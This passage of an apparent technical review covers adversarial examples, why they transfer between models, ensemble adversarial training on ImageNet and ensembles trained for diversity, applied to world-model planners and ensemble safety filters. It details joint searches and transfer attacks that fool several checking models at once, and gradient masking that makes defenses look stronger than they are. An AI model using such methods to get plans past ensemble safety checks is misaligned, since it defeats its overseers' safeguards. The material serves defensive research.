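where $L$ is the loss, $t$ the target label and $y$ the correct one. The first term pushes $f$ towards the target, and the second keeps the other networks correct. He then tried the images on a newly trained network that had played no part in the search, and repeated the mislabeling experiment in its harder version, with each class relabeled as the next one in the list. The table compares his attack with the standard one, under a limit on the change to each pixel and under a limit on the perturbation's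 total length.

| Limit | Attack | Target label from attacked network | Target label from new network | Correct labels after training on the images | Shifted labels after training on the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel | Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Each pixel | Nakkiran | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Total length | Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Total length | Nakkiran | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

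His images fooled the attacked network almost every time and the new network almost never. Networks trained on the images learned hardly anything about the correct labels. They learned to match the visible content to the false labels, as a person would.

Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data has no fragile pattern. The images were all black or all white with some pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can separate the two kinds even after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, and a network stopped early in training was robust. Once the network had fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. Ensemble members trained on the same dataset share its wrong labels, so these errors could conceivably transfer too, but Nakkiran did not test that.

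Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all adversarial inputs come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images fit their explanation of transfer, because a new network could learn almost nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer. Both sides therefore agree that the two kinds of error exist. For an ensemble, the open question is which kind a search tends to find.

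Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that transfer depends heavily on how much each pixel is allowed to change. They attacked one network on CIFAR-10 and recorded how much each successful perturbation changed the averaged output of four others, which differed from it only in their random starting weights. They scaled the change so that 1 corresponds to the usual difference in output between real images of the two classes. With a limit of 1/255 per pixel, 64% of the successful perturbations scored below 0.1, meaning the other networks hardly responded to them. That share fell to 40% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. At the largest limit, an ordinary gradient search almost always ended up changing patterns that all the networks used. This is a bad sign for planners, which usually have no such limit, although the experiment covers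 only networks of one design trained on the same data.

Crawford and colleagues also found a test that takes little compute and exposes many errors specific to one network. They applied small random crops, rotations and similar changes to the adversarial images. Images from the standard attack kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but images built by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label 86% of the time. By analogy, a planner could add small random changes to a plan and check whether the world model still predicts success. This might catch errors specific to one world model, but shared errors would probably pass the check.

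### What makes models learn the same features

If shared features cause transfer, changing how strongly the data determines those features should change the transfer rate. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tests this in networks small enough to analyze exactly. Each network receives evidence for several classes and has to name the class with the most evidence. It first compresses the evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, so it stores the classes along overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Because of the overlap, evidence for one class also shifts the scores of others, and an attacker can combine many of these small shifts to change the answer.

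In one experiment, pairs of networks started from different random weights and trained on one of three kinds of data. When the pieces of evidence occurred independently, the networks arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, they led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. The networks' design and size stayed the same, so the correlations in the data account for the difference.

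When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial inputs. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial inputs, but not that it is always the cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that it is the main cause, but they could vary superposition directly only in toy models.

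Work on larger classifiers also finds that transfer depends on what the models have in common. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that a shared backbone, the main part of the network, mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. An ensemble can therefore look diverse under one attack but not another. The paper also warns that a low transfer rate may reflect a poorly matched pair of models rather than a robust target.

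Adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to a model's training data, makes each model more robust but seems to make different models fail in more similar ways. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that classifiers trained this way remain sensitive to the same parts of the input even when their designs differ. A plain attack transferred between them about as well as OPS, the best single-source method on ImageNet. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covers 36 models, likewise finds that adversarial inputs built on adversarially trained models transfer better than those built on ordinary ones. This is probably because the training removes many of the errors specific to one model and leaves the shared ones.

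### Digits with an added XOR pattern

Tramèr and colleagues also asked whether transfer is inevitable between two models that are both accurate and easy to fool. They built a counterexample from the 3s and 7s. On the original digits, adversarial inputs with a length of 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then allowed pixels to take negative values and changed two pixels, $p$ and $q$, near the center of each image. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. This is the pattern of XOR, the logical operation that is true when two values differ.

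The product $pq$ now identifies the digit, since it is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. A quadratic model can use this product. A linear model can only add a weighted sum $w_p p + w_q q$ to its score, and if each sign is equally common, that sum averages zero for both digits. The linear model therefore ignores the two pixels and still relies on the strokes.

Both models remained easy to fool. A standard gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation transferred to the other model. Ensemble designers hope for this lack of transfer, and some training methods are designed to produce it.

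The measured transfer rate is zero in both directions, but that doesn't protect against a joint search. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker can fool both models at once by combining the two perturbations. Neither perturbation undoes the other, because the linear model ignores the change to the central pixels and the quadratic model relies on those pixels rather than on the strokes. With only two classes, both models then give the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

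The combined perturbation is only moderately larger than the separate ones. If two perturbations of lengths $a$ and $b$ lie at right angles, their sum has length $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. If $k$ models each need a perturbation of length $a$, all at right angles to one another, the sum has length $a\sqrt{k}$, so fooling five models takes a perturbation about 2.2 times as long as fooling one. Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients on ImageNet were nearly perpendicular, which is consistent with this, since an attacker can add up a step for each network.

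World models can therefore make the same mistake for different reasons. A plan might exploit one flaw in the first model and an unrelated flaw in the second, so that both wrongly predict that it reaches the goal. The plan has to exploit all the separate flaws at once, which may be harder than with images. A plan of 25 steps with two numbers per step has only 50 numbers, compared with 784 pixels in an image of a digit, so changes that exploit one model are more likely to interfere with changes that exploit another.

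### The same function with rotated representations

The XOR models disagree under attack because they compute different functions. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built two networks that compute exactly the same function, yet some attacks still fail to transfer between them. Whether an attack transfers depends on where it enters the network.

The first network turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, the representation $\phi(x)$, and takes a weighted sum of them:

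$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

The second uses the same representation after a rotation, with its weights rotated to match:

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

Here $Q$ is a matrix that rotates or reflects the list. The rotation of the weights cancels the rotation of the representation, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input has the same effect on both.

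Now suppose the attacker instead adds the same $\delta$ to each network's internal representation. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. For example, in two dimensions, suppose the first network's output depends only on its first internal number and the second's, after a rotation by 90 degrees, depends only on its second. Raising the first number in both networks then changes only the first network's output.

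For the attack that most affects the first network, the fraction of the effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is random, this fraction is positive half the time and negative half the time, so the attack is as likely to push the second network in the wrong direction as in the intended one. Its average size is about

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

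For $H = 512$, this is about 3.5%. Gupta and colleagues derive a bound that puts the chance of the second network showing at least a fifth of the original effect, in either direction, below 1 in 10,000.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran an experiment. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, changing only the random seed. They then took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign all 20 images to one chosen class. They used one, three, five or seven of the networks in the search and tested the result on networks left out of it. The perturbation changed the images in some runs and the numbers inside one of the networks' layers in others.

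Perturbations of the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the networks that had been left out. Perturbations of the internal layers fooled the networks they were built on but mostly failed on the others. Attacks on the first layer tested sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. Neither a larger perturbation nor a search over more networks noticeably improved transfer from the internal layers.

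The image perturbations in this experiment were large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit, 0.25 per pixel, is about eight times the 8/255 that Nakkiran used. Large perturbations favor transfer, so the near-equal success on new networks doesn't show that small ones would transfer as well. The contrast with attacks on internal layers is more informative, because those attacks did not transfer well at any size. Gupta and colleagues also tested language models, where attacks on internal representations transferred only between models with closely aligned representations.

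### Action sequences as inputs common to all models

A latent world model predicts from a latent state and an action, as Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues describe in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026). Separately trained models usually have different latent spaces, so a latent vector that causes errors in one model may be meaningless in another. But an action such as "turn left by 10 degrees" enters every model in the same form, whatever numbers each model then uses to represent it, so an action sequence has the same meaning in all of them.

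Adversarial plans can be classed as attacks on inputs rather than on representations, though this is an inference and not a result from experiments on planners. If so, an action sequence can mislead several models even when their latent spaces differ enough to block an attack on representations. In some ensembles, such as the one in the safety filter of Seo and colleagues, the latent spaces don't differ, because all the members use latent states from one encoder.

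Adversarial plans can still transfer under this result, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Transfer is perfect in the rotation example because the two networks agree on every possible input. Training world models on the same recordings only pushes them to agree on situations like those in the recordings. As *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* points out, gradient-based planners choose actions without regard to whether they resemble the training data, so the search often reaches situations where training doesn't push the models to agree.

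The models' predictions outside that region depend on what they learned inside it. Suppose that in every recording of a robot arm, the gripper closes only when it is already touching an object, and the object then moves. The gripper closing then helps predict that the object will move, and every model in the ensemble may learn to rely on it. A planner can break the pattern by closing the gripper in empty air, and all the models would wrongly predict the same movement. When the recordings contain nothing relevant to a situation, the models are more likely to disagree, as ensemble designers hope.

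## Ensemble adversarial training on ImageNet

If separately trained models share many of their errors, designers can find inputs that fool existing models and train a new model on them with the correct labels. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues did this with ImageNet classifiers in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Their models withstood most of the transfer attacks of the time. They also published the models, and other researchers have attacked the same three networks ever since. This has produced a long record of how well a defense built on known errors works against better methods of finding new ones.

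### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for the model $h$ that solves

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(h(x'), y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, an attacker changes each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ to make the loss $L$ as large as possible. The outer minimization adjusts the model to make this worst-case loss small on average. The inner problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network, so in practice the trainer runs an attack and trains on whatever inputs it produces.

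An iterative attack comes closer to the true maximum than a one-step attack, but it needs a gradient computation for each of its many steps on every image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had therefore trained an Inception v3 on ImageNet with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method targeted at the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Their model resisted one-step attacks but failed against iterative ones. Iterative attacks had transferred badly in their tests, so they expected the model to be safe from attackers who couldn't see its parameters, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that such attackers could still fool it.

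### Gradient masking

When a one-step attack is used to approximate the inner maximum, the training loss can be low for two different reasons. The model may be robust, so that no small change to an image raises the loss much. Alternatively, damaging changes may still exist, but the gradient no longer points towards them, so the one-step attack misses them. The second case is possible because the attacks come from the network being trained, so an update to its parameters can weaken the attack instead of strengthening the defense.

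This is gradient masking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* as breaking the attacker's optimizer while leaving the decision boundaries roughly where they were. Tramèr and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behavior its designers didn't intend.

They found clear signs of it in the adversarially trained Inception v3. The one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. The gradient's average size had grown from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not vanished. But the loss now curved sharply close to each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss a little farther away.

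Two attacks that need little computation got around the problem. The first takes a small random step before the gradient step, within the same total budget. It raised the model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, while two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better start than the model's own gradient. The second attack transferred one-step perturbations built on four other networks. These caused error rates of 35% to 36%, higher than the same attack achieved with full access to the model.

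Training on the randomized attack did not fix this at first. A network trained this way on handwritten digits correctly classified more than 90% of the inputs from that attack, but 18% of those from a 20-step attack. The 2020 revision of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* adds that Wong and colleagues later made similar one-step training work by tuning the sizes of the random step and the gradient step.

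### Training on inputs built against other models

The remedy that Tramèr and colleagues proposed takes part of the attack out of the new network's control:

1. Take a few ordinary trained networks and freeze their parameters.
2. For each training batch, pick at random either one of the frozen networks or the network in training.
3. Build one-step adversarial inputs on the chosen network and put them, with their correct labels, in place of half the images in the batch.
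4. Update only the network in training.

The new network can't weaken an attack built on a frozen one, so the only way to lower the loss on those inputs is to classify them correctly. The frozen networks' gradients also never change, which means that a trainer can compute them once in advance for the whole training set. (Tramèr and colleagues computed them during training.)

The word "ensemble" refers only to the source of the training inputs. The trained model is a single network, unlike an ensemble whose members vote or are compared at prediction time. Some research papers confuse the two. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) describes one of the three released networks as an ensemble of three Inception v3 models, and *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) classifies all three networks as "robust ensembles".

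Two of the three trained models are Inception v3 networks. The first was trained with two frozen networks, an Inception v3 and a ResNet, and the second with the same two plus a frozen Inception ResNet v2. The third model is an Inception ResNet v2, trained with a frozen Inception v3 and a frozen Inception ResNet v2.

For the test, Tramèr and colleagues built attacks on three networks that were not used in training, an Inception v4 and two ResNets. They used five attack methods on each network and on all three jointly, which makes 20 transferred attacks, and limited the change to each pixel to 16/256. The last column of the table gives the highest error rate that any of the 20 attacks caused.

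| Network | Training | Error on clean images | Error under one-step white-box attack | Error under worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Standard adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
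| Inception ResNet v2 | Standard adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

These rates include images that the networks get wrong without any attack. For Inception ResNet v2, the worst transferred attack added 24.8 percentage points to the clean error rate after ordinary training, 14.7 after standard adversarial training and 6.8 after ensemble adversarial training.

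Adding a third frozen network lowered the Inception v3's worst error by only 0.6 points, but it raised the error under the one-step white-box attack by 13 points, because fewer of the training attacks were computed on the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from computing attacks on networks other than the one being trained, and that variety among those networks adds little. They also measured less gradient masking, as the one-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the attainable loss on the two Inception v3 networks, up from 7% with standard adversarial training.

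The defense did not work against an attacker with access to the parameters. Iterative and randomized white-box attacks were about as effective as they were against the standard adversarially trained Inception v3, where the error rates were 58% and 65%. The 20 transferred attacks were also fairly weak by later standards. The most successful were one-step attacks, and attacking all three outside networks jointly worked no better than attacking one at a time.

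### A guarantee for similar attackers

Tramèr and colleagues also give a theorem. Informally, if the trained model is robust to the attackers seen in training, its error on a future black-box attacker is bounded, provided that this attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than the earlier ones. With high probability,

$$R(h, \mathcal{A}^*) \le \hat R(h, \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}) + \mathrm{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) + c_N.$$

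Here $\hat R$ is the model's average loss on the adversarial inputs in its training data, $R$ is its expected loss on inputs from the new attacker $\mathcal{A}^*$, and $c_N$ shrinks to zero as the number $N$ of training inputs grows.

The condition is in the middle term, the discrepancy. Any two models agree at some rate on a training attacker's inputs and at some rate on the new attacker's inputs. For each training attacker, the largest gap between these two rates is taken over all pairs of models, and the discrepancy is the average of these largest gaps over the training attackers. It is small if the old and new attacks rank models by robustness in much the same way.

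More training data does not reduce this term, and nobody can compute it for an attack that doesn't exist yet. For large networks it may well be close to its maximum of 1, since a flexible enough family will contain two models that agree on one set of inputs and disagree on the other. If so, the bound gives no useful guarantee. I read the theorem as a precise statement of the assumption behind the defense, and evidence that the assumption holds has to come from experiments.

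### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain held a competition at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks and defenses, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense. Attackers could change each pixel only up to a limit, which ranged from 4 to 16 out of 255 depending on the image. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 won the first round against 69 other submissions. It scored 95.3%, and 97.9% on clean images. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, so other teams could build on it or attack it directly. The organizers entered it as a baseline in the final round, which had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. Kurakin and colleagues report that it came 56th, with an average of 77.3% and an accuracy of 1.9% against the attack that lowered it most. By then the attacks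 had improved, the model was public and the images were new, and the results don't show how much each change contributed to the fall.

Other defenses had similar gaps between their average and their worst case. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning defense, which cleaned each image with trained denoisers and averaged the outputs of four networks, two of them ensemble-trained. It scored 95.3% on average and 11.8% against its worst attack. The team with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, came 24th. It randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released Inception ResNet v2. The worst case is more relevant to a planner, which keeps only its best-scoring candidate.

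Targeted attacks succeeded much less often than untargeted ones. The best targeted attack fooled the defenses 40% of the time, compared with 78% for the best untargeted attack. The team that won both attack tracks saw no transfer of targeted errors in its own tests, so it optimized directly against networks that other teams were likely to use.

### Stronger transfer attacks

That team's method added momentum to the iterated attack. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, give the update as

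$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Here $g$ is a running sum of past gradients, and with $\mu = 1$ all have equal weight. The paper suggests that momentum helps the search get past the small regions, mapped by Liu and colleagues, where only one network is wrong.

They tested the momentum attack on 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, so here the success rates start from zero. Images made using a single undefended network fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 at most 16% of the time. They then searched for images that fool six networks jointly, including two of the three released networks, and tested them on the third, leaving out each released network in turn. These images fooled the two Inception v3 networks 38% and 40% of the time and the Inception ResNet v2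 23% of the time, about twice the rates of the plain iterated attack. Both attacks fooled the six networks taken together more than 99% of the time, so including two adversarially trained networks did almost nothing to stop a joint search.

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, asked why the defended networks still resisted transfer fairly well. They mapped which parts of an image each network relied on. Ordinary networks used similar regions and the defended ones used different regions, so a perturbation tuned to the first kind tended to miss. Their attack therefore optimizes one perturbation for many slightly shifted copies of the image at once,

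$$\max_{x'} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x'), y),$$

where $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ and $j$ pixels and $w_{ij}$ gives smaller shifts more weight. Networks respond almost identically to small shifts, so blurring the gradient of the unshifted image gives nearly the same result at a fraction of the cost.

The first four rows of the table come from their joint search on four undefended networks. The last row comes from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), which searched on only two, Inception v3 and Inception v4.

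| Attack | Inception v3, two frozen networks | Inception v3, three frozen networks | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Momentum, random resizing and shifted copies | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |
| Multi-scale transformation (2025) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |

All of these searches used undefended networks. By changing only how they searched, the attackers raised their success rate against the best of the three released models from 13% to more than 80%.

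The 2020 revision of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* concedes much of this. Networks such as ResNet contain skip connections, which carry signals around a block of layers. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) found that attacks transfer better when they give more weight to the gradient that flows through these connections. The revision reports that this attack cut the accuracy of the Inception ResNet v2 to 22%, whereas no transferred attack in the original tests had pushed it below 73%. It maintains that the training still makes a network more robust, but by much less than the first results implied.

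Recent attacks mostly try to avoid solutions that fit one network too closely. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply one penalty to a candidate if the attack gets much weaker at some nearby point, and another if the gradient nearby is steep. They argue that either penalty alone can fail, for example on a small flat patch surrounded by sharp changes.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes a result more favorable to adversarial training. When inputs were crafted on ResNet-50 with the plain iterated attack, an undefended Inception v3 had an error rate of 17.7%. A stronger gradient-based attack raised that rate to 81.9%, but raised an adversarially trained model's rate only from 39.7% to 49.7%. Much of that 39.7% is probably ordinary error, because several weak attacks all gave about 40%. So some adversarially trained models resist some of the newer attacks,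 at least when the attacker crafts the inputs on a single network.

### What carries over to planners

The equivalent for a world model would be to collect plans that fooled earlier models, carry them out, and train a new model on what happened. The ImageNet results suggest that this should help against plans that a similar search finds on similar models. It should help much less against an improved planner, even one that has no access to the new model during its search.

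Most planners do see it, so they are like iterative white-box attackers, and ensemble adversarial training failed against those attackers from the start.

A search can also leave the training set by making a kind of change that the training did not cover. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to every pixel. They rotated each digit by 20 degrees and then ran an ordinary iterative attack. Accuracy fell to 65%, whereas rotation alone left it above 95%. When they also flipped five random pixels, accuracy fell below 50%. A planner has no perturbation budget, so it can make even more kinds of change.

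Gradient masking is a risk for planners too, though this is an inference from classifiers. If designers train a world model on the failures of a gradient-based planner that searches it, the planner may stop finding adversarial plans because the model's gradients have become useless. The model would then look safer than it is. Two easy ways to check for this would be to start the planner from randomly perturbed action sequences and to run the cross-entropy method, which uses no gradients, on the same model.

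## Ensembles trained so that members fail on different inputs

Ensemble adversarial training produces one model that resists errors found in other models. Designers can instead keep several models and train them together so that an input that fools one doesn't fool the rest. Each member may still be easy to fool on its own, but the ensemble is safe if no single input fools all its members, or enough of them to decide a vote.

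Between 2019 and 2021, researchers proposed four well-known methods for training ensemble members to fail on different inputs: ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS. Each method penalizes similarity between members but measures it in a different way.

### Different second choices

When a small change pushes a classifier off the correct label, the classifier often gives the label that it had ranked second. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, therefore trained members to rank the wrong labels differently. Their method is called ADP, for adaptive diversity promoting. For each training image, it takes the probabilities that a member gives to the wrong classes and scales them into a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $\tilde M$, the diversity of the ensemble is

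$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(\tilde M^\top \tilde M).$$

For two members whose vectors form an angle $\theta$, this equals $1 - \cos^2\theta$. It is 0 when the members divide probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 when they assign it to entirely different wrong classes. Training rewards a high $\log(\mathrm{ED})$ and a high entropy of the averaged prediction. Without the entropy term, every member could assign all its probability to the correct class, leaving none on the wrong classes to diversify.

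For three members and ten classes, Pang and colleagues proved that the ideal solution assigns each member three wrong classes of its own. For a picture of a dog, one member might divide its remaining probability among "car", "frog" and "ship", and the other two members would avoid those labels. An attack that moved all three members off "dog" should then produce different wrong labels, so comparing the labels would reveal it. However, the proof concerns ideal outputs on training images, and the training objective does not directly control outputs on images that an attacker searches for.

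The tests used ensembles of three small ResNets on CIFAR-10. ADP raised the individual members' error rates from about 8.5% to 9.5% but slightly lowered the ensemble's error rate. An iterative attack on the whole ensemble, which could change each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble and 48.4% for the ADP ensemble. Attacks built on one member also transferred less to the others with ADP.

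They then used the diversity measure as a disagreement test. Even when perturbations were large enough to fool the ADP ensemble almost every time, the measure separated the perturbed images from normal ones fairly well. These standard attacks searched only for a wrong label, so the result may not hold for a planner that is also penalized for disagreement.

### Opposing gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compared the members' gradients instead of their outputs. If two members' gradients point in different directions, a small step that raises one member's loss should do little to the other's. Their penalty, the gradient alignment loss or GAL, is

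$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b)\big),$$

where $J_a$ is the loss of member $a$ and the sum covers all pairs of members. The most closely aligned pair contributes the most.

For two members, the ideal cosine between their loss gradients is $-1$, because any small step that raises one member's loss then lowers the other's. In an ensemble of $N$ members, the average cosine between pairs of gradients can't be lower than $-1/(N-1)$, which is $-0.25$ for five members. At that limit, the gradients (scaled to equal length) add up to zero, and no small step can raise every member's loss. Perpendicular gradients give much weaker protection, because a small step along their sum raises every member's loss.

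Kariyappa and Qureshi tested five-member ensembles against an attacker who trained a similar ensemble on the same data and used it to craft adversarial inputs. With small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and changes limited to 0.03 per pixel, the most damaging attack left the ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. At a limit of 0.09, accuracy fell to 3.2% and 11.7%, respectively. GAL also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

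Ensemble adversarial training did better on the same networks, with 66.5% accuracy at the smaller limit, 30.5% at the larger one, and 87.9% on unaltered images. On another network design, combining it with GAL raised the worst accuracy from 59.9% to 66.9% at the smaller limit and from 38.6% to 54.2% at the larger one. GAL may therefore improve other defenses, though all these attacks came from outside models.

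### Separate non-robust features

Earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues traced transfer to non-robust features that several networks learn from the same data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, tried to make each member rely on different ones. Their training procedure repeats these steps:

1. Take a training image $x$, such as a cat, and an unrelated image $x_s$, such as a dog.
2. Change the dog image slightly until one of member $j$'s internal layers responds to it almost as it does to the cat.
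3. Train every other member to label the altered image "dog".

The altered image in step 2 is

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $f_j^l$ is the output of layer $l$ in member $j$. The image still looks like a dog, but it carries the non-robust features by which member $j$ recognizes cats. Ilyas and colleagues had labeled such images "cat". DVERGE gives them their visible label, so the other members learn to ignore the features that member $j$ relies on.

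All DVERGE members take turns in both roles, so each learns to avoid the others' current weaknesses. In ensemble adversarial training, only one network learns and the rest stay frozen. A DVERGE member may also keep using non-robust features that the other members don't share, which helps preserve its accuracy on ordinary images.

Yang and colleagues report that transfer between members almost disappeared, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Resistance to outside attacks grew as they added members. They also found that ADP and GAL did little to diversify the members' weaknesses. They designed DVERGE mainly for attackers who can't see the parameters, and recommend adding adversarial training to defend against those who can. Low transfer between members isn't enough to stop such attackers, because in the XOR example of Tramèr and colleagues, a joint search succeeded even though nothing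 transferred between the two models.

### Smooth models and similar models

Models with different gradients at the original image can still make the same errors farther away. *TRS* (2021) illustrates this with two decision boundaries that run close together but zigzag, so that their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. An input that crosses one boundary will usually cross the other too. The ImageNet networks of Liu and colleagues also had almost perpendicular gradients and boundaries in nearly the same places.

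TRS, short for transferability reduced smooth ensemble, therefore penalizes both aligned gradients and gradients that change quickly. A model is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. When an attacker moves an input a distance $r$ along the first model's gradient, the second model's loss then grows by at most

$$\Delta J_2 \le r\,\|\nabla_x J_2\|\cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta r^2.$$

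Perpendicular gradients remove the first term, and smoothness keeps the second small. This is the idea behind the paper's upper bound on transfer. The second term grows with the square of the distance, so the protection is strongest for small perturbations and weakens quickly when a search can move far from its starting point. *TRS* reports less transfer between members, and better results than six other ensemble methods under eight white-box attacks.

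Making models smoother without also making their gradients differ can increase the transfer of adversarial inputs between them. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) lowered models' Lipschitz constant, which is the largest amount by which a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Individual models became more robust, but adversarial inputs transferred more often between them. This may be because smoothing, like adversarial training, mainly removes errors specific to one model, but that is a guess.

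The lower bound on transfer in *TRS* points the same way. The paper summarizes it as

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1 - S},$$

where $S$ is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. Making the models smoother raises $C$ and lowers $k$, so a pair with similar gradients is guaranteed more transfer. The bound says little about models whose gradients differ sharply at even one input, so for real networks it is better evidence of a tendency than of an actual transfer rate.

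Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's remedy is a training method called LOTOS. Each layer of a model amplifies some directions of its input more than others, and LOTOS adds a penalty that pushes the most amplified directions of corresponding layers in different members towards being perpendicular. The designer of a world-model ensemble faces the same trade-off, since smoothing every member might remove adversarial plans that fool one model but make the remaining plans more likely to fool every model.

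### How much two models must disagree

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give a simple limit on how much a similar model can help. A Rashomon set contains all the models of some type that perform almost as well as the best one. Suppose an attacker builds a set of inputs $S'$ against the best model $\hat f$. The error rate $L_{S'}(f)$ of any other model $f$ then satisfies

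$$|L_{S'}(f) - L_{S'}(\hat f)| \le H_{S'}(f, \hat f),$$

where $H_{S'}$ is the share of the attacked inputs on which the two models give different answers. If the attack fools $\hat f$ on 90% of its inputs, and $f$ disagrees with $\hat f$ on only 10% of them, the attack must fool $f$ on at least 80%.

This inequality doesn't include disagreement on ordinary data. Two world models could often differ on test recordings and still agree on the plans that the search finds. Disagreement is also necessary but not sufficient, because with more than two classes $f$ may replace one wrong answer with another.

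Hsu and colleagues calculate exactly how much an attack on one linear model harms another. They measure the harm by the margin, which is how far an input lies on the correct side of a model's boundary. Moving every input a distance $\eta$ in the worst direction for a model with weights $\hat w$ lowers the margin of a model with weights $w$ by $\eta\|w\|\cos(w, \hat w)$. The attack has no effect if the two models' weights are perpendicular. It has its full effect if their boundaries are parallel but shifted, even though two such models can give different answers on many inputs.

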